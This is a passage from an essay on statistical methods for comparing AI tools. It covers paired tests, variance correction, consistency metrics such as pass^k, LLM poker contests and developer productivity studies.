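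The method can give false results if researchers choose *u* after seeing the data, a weakness that matters well beyond poker. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, took the 10,000 hands from the Pluribus experiment and adjusted *u* after seeing the results. One version showed all 14 players winning at least 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. Other versions appeared to show, with overwhelming statistical significance, that Pluribus was a winner or that it was a loser. Kim and Sandholm accept the original finding about Pluribus, but conclude that researchers must choose *u* before they look at the data.

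### Fairer comparisons between AI tools

The equivalent of playing the same cards from both seats is to give two AI tools the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for both and some are hard for both, and neither kind says anything about which tool is better. Suppose both attempt 300 tasks. Tool A succeeds on 240 and tool B on 256. If each had attempted a different 300 tasks, a gap of 16 could easily be chance. But suppose that on the shared tasks, B alone succeeded on 24 and A alone on 8. McNemar's test uses only these two numbers:

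(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 8,

which is well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If two tools with success rates of 80% and 85% differ on only a tenth of tasks, about 310 shared tasks are enough to tell them apart, instead of 900 separate tasks for each.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) uses this test to compare settings of the same agent. A task counts as solved only if every run succeeds. The paper adds a second test that detects smaller changes, such as an improvement from one success in three runs to two.

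A user can also correct for an easy or hard sample of tasks, as AIVAT corrects for good or bad cards. Suppose a company's old tool succeeded on 72% of thousands of past tasks, and a new tool succeeds on 84% of a sample of 200 of them. The old tool had succeeded on 76% of those 200, so the sample was slightly easy. If the two tools' results have a correlation of 0.5, the best correction subtracts about 0.4 points from the new tool's rate for each point by which the old tool's rate on the sample exceeded its overall rate, giving roughly 82%. With this correction, the company needs about a quarter fewer tasks to get an equally precise estimate.

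The equivalent of scoring decisions is to grade the steps of a task as well as the outcome. Suppose a customer service agent skips an identity check in 5% of conversations, and one skipped check in a hundred leads to a fraudulent refund. Fraud then occurs about once in 2,000 conversations, but 100 conversations would probably contain about five skipped checks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check complete records of customer service conversations for such violations. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common.

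However, step grades lack AIVAT's mathematical guarantee, because nobody knows the exact probabilities in office work. A grader can also mark down an unusual method that works well, or miss the step that mattered. A company therefore still has to check whether the grades predict actual outcomes. It also has to decide what counts as success before reading the results, because choosing afterward can make either tool win.

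### When models play poker against each other

In *LLM Poker Arena*, Ohanian (2026) had six language models play two-player poker against each other, with 1,000 hands for each of the 15 pairings. Ohanian declared GPT-5.2 the clear winner, with a win rate of 143 big blinds per 100 hands.

| Model | Hands won | Big blinds per 100 hands | Total profit (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.3% | +143 | 71,663 |
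| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.9% | +90 | 44,831 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.6% | +87 | 43,547 |
| Grok 4.1 | 61.2% | +40 | 20,180 |
| Mistral Large | 35.7% | −42 | −21,242 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 63.9% | −318 | −158,979 |

Most of this ranking may be noise. Each model played 5,000 hands, and the play was wild, with Claude's winning pots averaging 146 big blinds. If the standard deviation of a model's result were 50 big blinds per hand, the standard deviation of its win rate over 5,000 hands would be about 71 big blinds per 100 hands. The gap of 53 between first and second place would then mean very little. Claude finished 1,284 chips ahead of Gemini, only slightly more than one 1,000-chip buy-in. DeepSeek won the most hands, but its wins were small and its losses large. Under the same assumption, those losses are too large to blame on luck, so DeepSeek probably was the worst player.

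Ohanian acknowledges that professionals need 50,000 to 100,000 hands for a reliable win rate, and suggests 5,000 to 10,000 per pairing in future.

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) was a more careful test. Its 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, in games of 100 hands. In early tests, a model that finished first in one seating arrangement went out early in another, so Vals AI had its first ten models play each of ten sets of deals in ten different seating arrangements. Even so, GPT-5.1 placed seven positions below GPT-5, and then GPT-5.2 came first. The models may have got worse and then better at poker, but a noisy test would also produce jumps this large between versions.

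### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Coverage, or pass@k, rewards a tool for succeeding at least once. A company that runs an agent unattended cares more about pass^k, the share of tasks on which all *k* attempts succeed. If *c* of *N* attempts at a task were correct, the unbiased estimate for that task is

pass^k = (*c* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*),

averaged over all tasks. Three tools with the same average success rate can score very differently.

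| Success rates by task | One attempt | At least one of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| Half at 100%, half at 80% | 90% | over 99.9% | 58% |
| Nine in ten at 100%, the rest at zero | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first tool is ideal when there is a reliable way to check its output, because a second attempt usually fixes a failure. Without such a check, the third may be better, since users can learn which tasks not to give it.

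Real agents fall in between. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-5 on tasks that involve operating a computer. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only 36% in all ten, so the outcome varied from run to run on about 42% of them.

Part of that variation came from the instructions. When the researchers rewrote them to state exactly what counted as success, the share of tasks that the agent solved three times out of three rose from 45% to 58%. This was slightly better than the 56% it reached with vague instructions and up to five retries, knowing only that it had failed. Retrying with an explanation of what was wrong gave 63%. Setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness was less dependable, making two smaller models more consistent and a third less so.

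Rankings by average success and by consistency are similar but not identical. On 84 game-programming tasks in *OpenGameEval* (2026), the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success (58%) but second by the share of tasks it solved in all 20 runs (47%). Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time.

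These figures for 20 runs are somewhat too high because they were calculated by raising each task's measured success rate to the twentieth power. A task with 19 successes out of 20 counts 36% as much as one with 20 successes, even though it failed once. The published figure for GPT-5.2 is 11.75%, but the model succeeded in every run on only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models answer easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It contains 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their scores fell only slightly, to between 94% and 98%, when all four tries at the same prompt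 had to be correct. They fell to an average of 86% when all 16 answers in a family, four for each version of the question, had to be correct.

If every attempt had succeeded independently with 97% probability, only about 60% of families would have passed. The models did better because their failures were concentrated in a few prompts. About half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed every time, and half from prompts it sometimes got right. Failing one version of a question was only a weak sign that the model would fail the others, so testing one wording reveals little about how the tool will handle a slightly different one.

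Kelly and colleagues selected prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots, especially in reading images, and the 86% does not estimate how often these models fail on everyday work. There is also no human figure to compare it with, because nobody asked people to answer 16 times. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did.

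Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task, and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, tolerance of rephrased instructions and technical faults, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. They measure the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the probability of success. This is 1 if the tool always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0 on this measure, though most users would consider that an improvement. This may partly explain why the reliability score improved slowly.

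Newer results suggest that consistency can improve quickly. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the share of families in *Humanity's First Exam* with all 16 answers right rose from 50% to 74%.

Users need to test a tool's stated confidence against its results before relying on it. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), coding agents that succeeded in 93% of runs reported an average confidence of 32%. In the poker contest, Gemini reported 90% confidence in decisions on hands that it won 38% of the time.

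### What users believe about their tools

Most people judge a tool by their impression of it, which can be wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in projects they knew well and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

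The result applies to early-2025 tools, and its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) collected follow-up data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers. The ten who returned from the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR considers these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If AI halved the time for half of all tasks and made no difference to the rest, the average saving would be 25%. But if developers held back 40% of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial would measure a saving of only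 19%. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but can't say by how much.

A newer design compares two AI models, so no participant has to give up AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The comparison is fair, but it covers only one task, so it can't show how much the newer model helps with other work.

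Psychologists were studying why impressions go wrong long before language models existed. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor who recommended a heart operation with an 8% risk of death. Participants rated the decision as better when the patient survived than when he died, although the doctor had the same information in both cases. Participants who were asked said the outcome should not affect their rating, so knowing about "resulting" (judging a decision by its outcome) is evidently not enough to prevent it.

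People also tend to forgive a person more readily than a machine. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants watch forecasts being made by a statistical model, a person, both or neither. The participants then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person.

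But people can also trust AI too much. In a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, Boston Consulting Group consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst's participants saw how every forecast turned out, whereas the consultants had a persuasive answer and no way to look up the right one. People may well judge a tool too harshly when its errors are visible, as when a program crashes, and too leniently when they are hidden in a plausible report. A written record helps with the harshness, but only spot checks of accepted answers help with the leniency.

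### When the tool changes first

A team that completes 50 suitable tasks a week needs 36 weeks to give each of two tools 900 separate tasks. Even the paired comparison takes six weeks. By then, one of the tools may no longer exist. Gemini 3.5 Flash was new when Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in the summer of 2026. By the time they began the final tests that autumn, Google had retired it and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A record still kept under the old name would have mixed results from two models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

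A record of an older version's results is still useful, but less than its length suggests. Suppose a tool succeeded on 80% of 500 tasks, and success rates typically shift by 5 points from one version to the next. As evidence about the new version, the old record is worth about 57 new tasks. Even 10,000 old tasks would be worth no more than 64 new ones, because knowing the old rate precisely doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how much it changed. Users learn more from a fixed set of their own tasks, with known answers, that they rerun on each new version. The set should stay private and include tasks that the current tool fails, or it will soon be too easy to show differences between versions.

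Comparing two tools sometimes takes more time than it saves. On the 45-minute task, a tool that succeeds 85% of the time saves 2.25 minutes more per task than one that succeeds 80% of the time, or 19 hours over 500 tasks. Finding out which tool is better would mean also trying the second one on about 310 tasks, which takes 57 hours at 11 minutes each. A single user is better off trying both on a few dozen tasks, keeping whichever looks better and accepting that the choice may be slightly wrong. A company with 50,000 such tasks to do before the next version could save almost 1,900 hours, so the comparison is worth making if it finishes in time.
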